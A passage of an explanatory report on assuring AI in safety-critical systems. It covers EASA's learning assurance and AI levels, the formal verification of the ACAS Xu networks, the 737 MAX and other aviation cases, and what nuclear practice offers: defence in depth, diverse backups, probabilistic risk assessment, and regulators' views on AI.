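EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". Since engineers cannot usefully inspect each weight, they examine the data and training that produced the weights. They must find and correct errors in the learning process until the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, withstands disturbances and works on data outside its training set.

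Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing up the other. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. In outline, the work goes as follows:

1. Engineers give the machine-learning part its requirements and define its operational design domain (ODD).
2. They collect data that represents the ODD, check its accuracy and completeness, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing.
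3. They train the model and record the data, tools and settings, so that they can trace how each version came about.
4. They verify the trained model on independent data, test its response to small disturbances and estimate how well it will perform on new inputs.
5. They transfer the model to the aircraft's computer and show that the change of hardware and software has not degraded its behaviour.
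6. They integrate it with the other systems and test the whole against the original requirements.

An auditor could use these records to discover that the training data for a landing guidance model included no snow-covered runways. The records would not show whether any of the model's weights were wrong. Learning assurance lets an auditor trace the model to its data, but not each output to a requirement.

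Estimating performance on new inputs is the hardest part. EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model may perform outside its training data. Known mathematical limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful, so developers depend heavily on test statistics and the judgement that their data is representative. EASA has sponsored research on this problem, data completeness, and robustness through a project called MLEAP.

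EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who will use them. Developers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model produced an output, while pilots need only enough information to decide what to do, given at the right moment. If developers cannot explain a model fully, EASA expects extra safety measures.

### AI levels and assurance levels

Besides the severity of a failure, EASA grades how much authority the AI has, on its scale from 0 to 3. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez on the subdivisions:

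| AI level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | Assists a person |
| 1B | Helps a person make decisions |
| 2A | Cooperates with a person |
| 2B | Collaborates with a person |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it |

These grades are separate from assurance levels A to E. A tool that recommends a cruising altitude might have AI level 1 and assurance level D. If a wrong recommendation could lead to a crash, the AI level would stay the same but the evidence would have to be much stronger.

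For now, EASA accepts only applications whose machine-learning parts are at assurance level C or below and whose models were trained on labelled examples before use. A developer cannot claim a lower level merely because the AI is a small part of a larger system. This restriction fits what testing can show. By the rule of three, demonstrating the level C limit of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without failure, which a fleet could accumulate. Demonstrating the level B limit would take 30 million.

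Mitchell says EASA expects no approvals of AI at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at level 3B only in 2050.

### The state of the rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU AI Act and set general requirements for trustworthy AI across aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect these requirements to the rules for each part of the industry (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). In September, Ryan (2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

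EASA told Halldale that the proposal would at first limit how critical AI's functions could be, and would not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation. Developers could retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants more restrictions. It says people must remain the only decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks, even those that only warn pilots of something the other instruments have not detected.

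EASA's March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, gives more detailed guidance for AI levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 for comment. According to EASA, it extends the guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two further ideas. An independent system could replace the human who oversees a level 3 AI. A developer could also lower the required assurance level by one by showing that the AI makes operations safer overall, though never for catastrophic failures. The second idea corrects an imbalance, because certification has traditionally counted the harm a system could do but not the accidents it could prevent. However, a developer would often have to estimate the benefit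 before the system entered service, and an overestimate would weaken the evidence requirements for that system.

European and American industry committees are writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 at EUROCAE, the European standards body, and ARP6983 at SAE International. According to the two bodies' slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it cannot be used above level C. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committees then hoped to publish in June 2026. Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) still described the standard as a draft in October, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as one in early December, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

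The FAA agrees that AI needs new methods. Its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the agency has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, sets out this gradual approach, which favours starting with low-risk functions and with models that stay fixed after training.

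In one such project, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose the function because it only advises the pilot, which put it at level D, where a failure would have only a minor effect. Collins described the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the two agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard this as proof that existing processes can accommodate a new algorithm. The experience is useful, but it offers little guidance on how to approve a function whose failure could cause a crash.

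The FAA also worries that the joint standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants requirements for the product's accuracy, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and behaviour inside and outside the ODD. The concern is reasonable because a careful process can still produce a poor model. But measuring the finished model is subject to the limits of testing, so evidence about the process and evidence about the product work better together.

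Work on level A is still at the research stage. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a safety argument for an AI that lines up an aircraft with the runway. It uses three "Overarching Properties" from an FAA-sponsored initiative. Intent means that the specification describes what people need, correctness means that the product meets the specification, and innocuity means that anything in the product that the specification does not require does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is especially hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can tell which of its weights it needs. The report calls for further work before the approach is robust and practical. Another American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes after a three-year project that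 AI needs new standards and certification processes.

### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof could provide some of the confidence that code inspection cannot. The most studied aviation example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Engineers examined the ACAS X family with adaptive stress testing.

ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a large table. An early version of the table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than three megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. As *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes, each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the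 other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

Engineers can look up any entry in a table, but the networks that compress it only approximate those entries and could be badly wrong for some untested combination of inputs. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) gives this as the reason researchers had to verify the networks separately.

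*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented a tool that could do this for every input in a chosen range. Each of a network's 300 inner neurons adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is negative. Each neuron is therefore either "on" or "off", and for any given combination of on and off neurons, the whole network is a set of linear equations.

A toy network with one input, x, and two neurons shows how a proof works. One neuron computes x − 1, the other computes x − 2, and the output is the first minus the second. Suppose the safety property is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 4. There are three cases to check:

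- If x is below 1, both neurons are off and the output is 0.
- If x is between 1 and 2, only the first is on and the output is x − 1, which is at most 1.
- If x is above 2, both are on and the output is (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1.

The property holds for every x in the range, including values that no test would try. Each neuron can be on or off, so 300 neurons could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by assuming a neuron is on or off only when it has to. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and proves the property if it can show that none exists.

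Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One states that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) overstates the result when it says Reluplex proved all ten properties. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-ranked advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and Reluplex found violations of it in most of the networks. It found a counterexample to a third property and ran out of time on a fourth. Counterexamples are useful too, because each gives engineers an exact situation to examine. Not every one is dangerous, since an unnecessary turn far from any other aircraft, for example, is a nuisance.

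Even the successful proofs did not show that the system prevents collisions. They concern the network's advice at a single moment, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move in response. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed a simplified version of this process. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder flying in a straight line, all of which make collisions easier to avoid. They still found cases in which the original networks led to a collision.

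The proofs also did not show that the networks agree with the table everywhere, or that rounding errors on the aircraft's computer would leave the results unchanged. The version of ACAS Xu that standards bodies published in 2020 uses tables, so no approved system depends on the prototype networks.

Verification tools have since become much faster. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* describes Marabou, a successor to Reluplex with a better search, and ReluVal, which tracks ranges of possible values through the network. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports a method that was faster than both Reluplex and Marabou on some properties. However, the computation required for exact verification can grow exponentially with network size. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* therefore describes Reluplex as practical for limited regions of input,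 but not for showing that a network follows an entire policy. Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, while a large language model has many billions. Properties worth proving are also hard to write for a language model, because a condition such as "the operator has misunderstood the alarm" cannot be expressed as a range of numbers, the way "the other aircraft is straight ahead" can be expressed as a range of angles.

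### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when conventional software follows its requirements. Its engines are larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

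On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, MCAS received a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down, as Boeing had specified for such a reading. The crews lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

The main error was in the hazard assessment. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews faced. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures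 would have prevented the design from relying on one sensor.

Strict development to level A would not have corrected this, because it would have checked the code against the same requirements. Software verification was still necessary, because Boeing's display software contained a separate error. An alert that the two sensors disagreed should have been standard on every aircraft, but it worked only on those whose airlines had bought an optional indicator. Boeing found the error in 2017 and planned to fix it in a later update.

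Analysts could repeat the main mistake when an AI is connected to a control room, even if the model has no fault. If they assume in the hazard analysis that an operator will spot bad advice within a minute, they may assign the AI a low assurance level, and nobody will gather the evidence that would have shown the assumption was wrong.

### How much of the safety comes from the standards

The lack of modern aircraft accidents caused by poor verification is strong evidence that careful verification works, but certified software can still have faults. In 2015 Boeing found in laboratory tests that the units controlling the 787's generators would shut down after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter would overflow. If all the units had started at the same time, the aircraft could have lost all its alternating-current power at once. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and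 on regularly until Boeing corrected the software.

Boeing found the fault after the aircraft had entered service, and the industry corrected it before anyone was hurt. Such corrections depend on several practices outside the software standards.

**Incident reporting.** In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA started a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which gives people who report honest mistakes some protection from penalties.

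**Common designs.** Thousands of aircraft have the same systems, so a lesson from one applies to all of them. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, injuring several people. Airbus traced the likely cause to a flight-control computer in which intense solar radiation could corrupt data. About four weeks later, regulators required a fix on around 6,000 aircraft. For most of them, the fix was to go back to an earlier version of the software.

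Approved aviation software changes slowly. Manufacturers keep it for years and must show the effects of any modification. This slow pace leaves time for rare faults to appear and keeps old evidence relevant, but it also delays improvements.

**Aviation regulators can ground aircraft.** This power helps only if they use it in time. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX, if left uncorrected, could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so, and did not let it return for 20 months.

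No study can measure how much each practice improved safety, because aviation introduced them together with better engines, training and weather forecasts. Regional accident rates suggest that design standards are only part of the explanation. Airlines in different regions fly many of the same certified aircraft types, but accident rates in Africa have been several times the world average in recent years. Older aircraft and differences in training, maintenance, airports and oversight all contribute to the difference. Design standards probably matter most for preventing failures that no crew could survive, while the other practices help people find mistaken assumptions that remain in designs that meet the standards.

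### Taking the method to other industries

Aviation has achieved very low accident rates with software controlling critical functions, and the case for copying it is that a water company or grid operator that followed the same rules should become safer too. The argument is sound for some parts of aviation's method. Any operator can classify failures by their consequences before deciding how much evidence to demand. Industry already has a comparable scheme in IEC 61508, with four safety integrity levels. Operators can also trace requirements to tests and have someone other than the developer check the results.

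EASA suggests that an AI tool supporting aviation work may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval suited to the risk. A water company could apply the same rule to a model that calculates coagulant doses. The model might need no approval of its own if an engineer recalculates the doses, but it would need approval if it sent them straight to the pumps.

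The argument is weaker where it depends on aviation's other practices. Waterworks differ in their rivers, pumps and layout, so experience at one plant is less useful at the next. Operators may keep incidents confidential for commercial or security reasons. A regulator can ground an aircraft type, and passengers can take another flight. But a city cannot go without water for 20 months while a supplier corrects its software, so an operator without a tested fallback may have to keep running a system it no longer trusts.

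Aviation's failure categories would also need adapting, because they are based mainly on a failure's effect on one aircraft and the people in it. A brief error in a grid controller might injure nobody directly but still cut off power to hospitals across a region. The severity of an outage therefore depends on its size, its duration and who loses power. Each service would need its own definition of "catastrophic" before the corresponding assurance level could be applied.

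Zietsman accepts that traceability fails for a neural network, but argues that it can still work for the documents that govern an AI, such as an agent's standing instructions. These documents could state what counts as success, how someone will check it and when the instructions expire. His companion study found that 37% of AI governance documents fell below a quality threshold, although the paper also promotes his own framework for writing them. Clear instructions would help an auditor, but even complete ones don't show that the model follows them.

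Zietsman describes a more immediately useful rule in DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools. When a tool changes, its approval no longer applies automatically, and the company using it must analyse which evidence still holds and renew the rest. If only the tool's surroundings change, the company must show that they remain equivalent. An operator whose supplier updates an AI model remotely could write this rule into its contract, to keep each new version out of the control system until someone has shown which earlier tests still apply.

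## What nuclear safety engineering offers

Aviation certification puts most of its effort into showing that critical equipment will not fail. Nuclear engineers also try to prevent failures, but they design plants on the assumption that some equipment will fail. They have to, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The chain reaction stops within seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat at first, and the plant must keep removing heat for days. This approach is attractive for AI because an operator who can't show that a trained model is reliable may still be able to show that the plant would survive the model's mistakes.

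### Five levels of defence in depth

Defence in depth means successive independent layers of protection, so that one failure alone does not cause harm. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, trace its place in nuclear design to WASH-1250, a US government safety report of 1973. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, later divided it into five levels:

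| Level | Purpose | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures and abnormal operation | Cautious design, good materials, careful construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and correct it | Control systems that bring pressure or temperature back to normal |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit an accident that has gone beyond the design | Protecting the containment building, improvised cooling |
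| 5 | Protect people from a release of radiation | Sheltering, iodine tablets, evacuation |

Each level should still work when the one before it has failed, so the levels need to be independent. At Fukushima they weren't, because one flood disabled equipment that several levels depended on. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, point out that designers had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the diesel generators before construction began. They warn that today's decisions about AI could contribute to an accident in the same way decades later.

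### Classifying functions by their importance

International standards and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sort a plant's safety functions into three categories. Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, play a principal role in safety. Category B functions make a significant contribution, and category C covers the rest. The United States has traditionally classified equipment only as "safety-related" or not. The category determines how strict the design rules and the evidence must be, as assurance levels do in aviation.

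Many category A functions are easier to test than flight controls. A flight-control computer must work every second, but a plant may go years without needing a protection system, so engineers state the protection system's reliability per demand. By the rule of three, demonstrating a target of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is laborious but possible. However, the simulated demands have to resemble real accidents, and there have been few to base them on.

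### The single-failure criterion

Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still do its job after any one of its components has failed. Designers usually meet it with spare equipment. A typical protection system has four channels, each with its own sensors, and shuts down the reactor when any two of them send a shutdown signal. A single channel therefore can't prevent a shutdown by failing to respond or cause one by raising a false alarm. With one channel out of service for maintenance, the system can still tolerate a failure in another.

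If each of four channels fails on one demand in 100, and the failures are independent, three or more will fail together on only about four demands in a million. But the single-failure criterion does not cover several channels failing from a common cause. Four channels that run the same faulty software, or copies of the same trained model, can all respond wrongly to the same accident.

### Separation

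Channels also need physical distance. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the sealing foam. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Because cables for supposedly independent systems ran close together, the fire disabled the emergency core cooling of one reactor. Operators used pumps outside that system to keep the core covered with water.

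A related rule is to keep protection separate from control. The control system runs the plant from moment to moment, and the protection system shuts it down when a measurement passes a limit. If both relied on one water-level sensor and it stuck at a high reading, the control system would cut the flow of water, and the protection system would not respond as the real level fell. Designers therefore make sure that enough protection still works when the control system fails.

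This rule suggests that AI might be acceptable for adjusting the plant for efficiency if a conventional protection system, with its own sensors, can stop the reactor when the adjustments go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want other components to guard AI wherever possible, but note that this is hard in a self-driving car, where the guard may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles. A reactor's protection system has an easier task because it can measure pressure and temperature directly.

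### Diverse backups

When nuclear plants began replacing electrical relays with computers, regulators worried that one software fault could disable every channel. Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required applicants to consider such a fault and show that the plant would cope, if necessary with a backup that works differently. In 2023 it began letting them use risk assessment to justify other solutions. Sizewell B in England, which opened in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a second one that uses magnetic logic instead of software.

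The requirement can be expensive. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a UK government taskforce, describes how a French reactor design was changed for Hinkley Point C in England. The original design had two protection systems, different enough to satisfy the French regulator. To meet British expectations, the designers added a third, a backup that uses no computers. The backup required 76 more equipment cabinets in each of the two units and control panels twice the size. Together with stricter rules for the air conditioning that cools the equipment, it also added two floors to the buildings that house the safety systems. Designing the backup alone took over a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions of pounds to the cost.

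### Probabilistic risk assessment

The principles so far tell engineers what to build, but not how likely an accident is. For that they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which works in these steps:

1. Analysts list the **initiating events** that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. For each one they draw an **event tree**, which branches at every safety system that should respond, according to whether it works.
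3. A **fault tree** for each system gives the probability of failure at its branch.
4. Multiplying along a path gives the frequency of that accident sequence.
5. Adding up all the sequences that end with a damaged core gives the **core damage frequency**.

A full assessment also estimates how often radiation would escape from the containment building and how many people would then fall ill or die.

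The first large probabilistic risk assessment was the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. One of its accident sequences for the Surry plant in Virginia starts with a small break in the pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, which the study estimated would happen about once in 1,000 years of operation. Pumps should then inject water from a tank and, when the tank runs low, recirculate the water that has collected on the floor.

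| After the small break | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Injection fails (probability about 0.009) | Core melts | 0.001 × 0.009 = 0.000009 |
| Injection works but recirculation fails | Core melts later | About 0.000006 |
| Both work | Core stays covered | Nearly all of the remaining 0.001 |

The two sequences that melt the core have a combined probability of 0.000015 a year, or once in about 67,000 years. The study estimated that core melt from all causes would occur about once in 20,000 years per reactor, so small breaks accounted for about 30% of the total. The calculation showed that a small, more frequent break could matter more than the sudden rupture of the largest pipe, which designers had concentrated on until then.

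### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The study met heavy criticism. Guerra and Khlaaf list its uncertain data on equipment reliability and its neglect of causes such as earthquakes and ageing. A 1978 review for the NRC found the method sound but the stated uncertainty far too small. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed, and operators didn't notice for eight minutes. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, and for more than two hours it let out cooling water as a small broken pipe would. The injection pumps worked as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments,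 cut back the flow, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the accident both vindicated PRA and exposed its limits. The 1975 study had rated this type of accident among the most probable and had shown how small failures could combine into a large one. But it dealt inadequately with people, since it included slips such as a valve left shut but barely considered that operators might deliberately turn down a working cooling system. Even a perfect calculation of the pumps' reliability would have missed that action, which was the decisive step in the accident. Analysts have since added human reliability analysis, but its estimates remain uncertain.

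The accident also exposed a failure to share experience. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the injection. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer urged the company to send out new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island. After the accident the American industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to spread such lessons.

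### What a risk assessment leaves out

A core damage frequency includes only the accident sequences that analysts have listed. If they omit a scenario, they in effect give it a probability of zero, however carefully they calculate the rest. A PRA for Fukushima could have included the loss of the diesel generators and still been far too optimistic if it underestimated the tsunami.

At least five commercial reactors have suffered a severe core melt: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Over the roughly 20,000 reactor-years that the world's reactors have run, that is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the rate estimated in the 1975 study. The comparison is only rough, because the study examined two American plants, Chernobyl's design was very different, and the three melted cores at Fukushima had one cause. Still, omitting accident scenarios would produce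 an underestimate like this one. PRA has been better at comparing the weak points within a plant than at predicting how often plants will melt down, and the post-Fukushima stress tests deliberately left out probabilities.

### Applying the method to AI

Researchers have begun to adapt PRA to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, gives assessors a list of aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, so that they are less likely to overlook a hazard. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm in society, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and record their reasons. Later that year, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI proposed splitting a scenario such as a cyberattack into steps. Assessors estimate the risk without AI, then use benchmark results and expert judgement to estimate how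 much a model would change it.

These methods address general-purpose models, and much of their input is judgement. A reactor PRA can draw on records of thousands of pumps and valves, but the Canadian, British and American regulators' *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) states that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component".

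Suppose an AI had to start the injection pumps in the small-break sequence. If it failed once in 1,000 demands, the frequency of a core melt from failed injection would rise only from 9 to about 10 in a million per year. If it failed once in ten, the frequency would rise to about 108 in a million, twice the study's total for all accidents. An analyst therefore needs to know which failure rate is right to judge whether the plant is safe.

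The regulators' statement goes too far if taken literally, because tests can show how often a small, fixed model fails in ordinary use. But it holds for rare accidents, where a protection function matters most, because there is hardly any data on them.

AI can also change the risk without being part of a safety system. The three regulators describe a model that analyzes a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. If the advice is poor, the turbine trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often. In a PRA, this would raise the frequency of an initiating event even if every safety system stayed as reliable as before. An operator who asked only whether the AI performed a safety function would miss this effect.

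### Goals and rules

Countries differ in how an operator must prove that a plant is safe. British law sets the operator a goal of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" and requires it to show that it has done so. In practice, the operator compares the cost of each improvement with its benefit. Fingleton reports that when a plant is close to the highest risk that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) normally accepts, the operator must make an improvement unless it costs more than ten times its benefit. If an improvement reduced risk by an amount valued at £1 million, the operator would have to spend up to £10 million on it. If the risk already met ONR's much stricter objective, the limit would be £1 million.

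American regulation has traditionally relied on detailed rules. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, the NRC gave operators a short list of ways to protect duplicate cables. One was to keep them more than 20 feet apart, with nothing flammable between them, and to install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. An inspector can easily check compliance with such a rule. But a rule written for one technology may fit another badly, and a plant can comply and still have an unusual weakness. The NRC has relied more on risk assessment since the 1990s, and since 2004 it has let operators choose a risk-based approach to fire protection.

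Under a goal-based system, an operator can propose a new technology such as AI before anyone has written rules for it. The operator must then make the case for it with little guidance on what would convince the regulator. Under detailed rules, the operator knows what to do, provided the rules cover the technology.

### Nuclear regulators on AI

In their 2024 paper, which is neither a requirement nor official guidance, the three regulators sort AI by the consequences of its failure and by its autonomy:

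| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1: the operator may have more freedom | Region 2: the model needs upkeep and controlled changes |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3: for example, help with designing or maintaining safety systems; outputs need robust checking | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection; the AI must work, or something more robust must limit the damage |

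A person may be technically able to check the output in region 4, but not in the time available. An error in region 3 can be just as serious if nobody finds it, and if several plants use the same tool, the error could affect them all.

The regulators mainly advise choosing the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI. If an operator uses AI, they suggest using conventional systems to limit its inputs and outputs, so that the plant's safety depends on the overall design and not on the model. They expect the most dangerous applications to be very hard to justify. For other applications, the benefit may clearly outweigh the risk, such as when a machine handles radioactive material in a sealed box so that a worker is not exposed to radiation.

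They also see a problem in the control room. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, and they are trained to trust their instruments because these are reliable and predictable. If an AI's display sits among those instruments, operators may trust it as much without the same reason to, or distrust it and get no benefit from it.

Later statements have added few technical requirements. NRC staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and concluded in October 2024 that the existing framework was generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. This conclusion mostly means that the rules don't prevent an application, and it doesn't tell an applicant how to prove that a neural network is safe. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on ways to use language software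 to analyse reports of plant events, with experts making the final judgement.

In Britain, ONR and the Environment Agency have run a "sandbox", where companies and regulators try out AI and robotics together in a controlled setting. According to slides published by the NRC, the IAEA was preparing guidance in 2023 that would take account of how autonomous an application is and how important it is to safety.

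As of early December 2026, no nuclear regulator appears to have accepted machine learning in a category A function or its American equivalent. The three regulators noted in 2024 that experience with AI in nuclear safety applications was limited and most of the work was still research. *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (Nuclear News, 2023) reported that the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years.

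### What plants use AI for

Nuclear plants have quickly adopted AI for paperwork. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum*'s finding that suppliers have offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 American reactors this year, and that most have accepted. The supplier Nuclearn has more than 65 American partners. Another supplier, Atomic Canyon, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August, after industry groups including INPO chose it through a competition (Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026)).

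NIVA answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and has a second assistant for operating experience (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). A tool that reliably found the Davis-Besse incident when an engineer asked about relief valves would serve the purpose for which the industry founded INPO. If it missed the incident, it could do harm, because the engineer might stop looking. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, March 2026) labels every screenshot of the tool's answers as "unverified output".

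The utility PG&E wants its AI search tool at Diablo Canyon in California to cut the time it takes to find documents from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. The language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon provide information to people and are not used in plant operations. They mostly belong in region 1, though a search that supports work on a safety system would belong in region 3.

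Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory combined a conventional tool for diagnosing faults with generative AI that explains the diagnosis to operators (Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*). Engineers can inspect the method that produces the diagnosis, but a bad explanation could still mislead the operator. One specialist quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) doubts that the industry will ever let AI take control of a reactor.

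### The dispute over relaxing regulation

Both governments are changing the regulations that apply these principles, partly because AI companies want more electricity for their data centres. In May 2025 a US executive order told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. The NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing in July 2026 (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and further changes to licensing and oversight in September (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from government demonstration projects (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The UK government is carrying out all of Fingleton's recommendations and expects to finish by the end of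 2027 (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*).

Guerra and Khlaaf, who both support nuclear power, object that politicians are weakening its safeguards without evidence. They argue that a fixed deadline makes little sense for a design with no safety record, and that the White House has undermined the NRC's independence. They also defend the standard assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe threshold. The main international bodies still support this assumption, which the executive order implied was unscientific, and critics have not produced an alternative backed by good human data at low doses.

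Fingleton's case is that regulation has become disproportionate and has helped make Britain the most expensive country in which to build nuclear projects. One example is ONR's objective for the dose to a member of the public in normal operation. It combines an acceptable risk of death of one in a million per year with an assumed risk of 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

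This is less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives in a year anyway. In another case, designers added expensive air filters to a reactor to reduce the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Money spent this way can't be used to reduce larger risks. The examples are persuasive, but the taskforce chose them and did not publish the evidence behind them.

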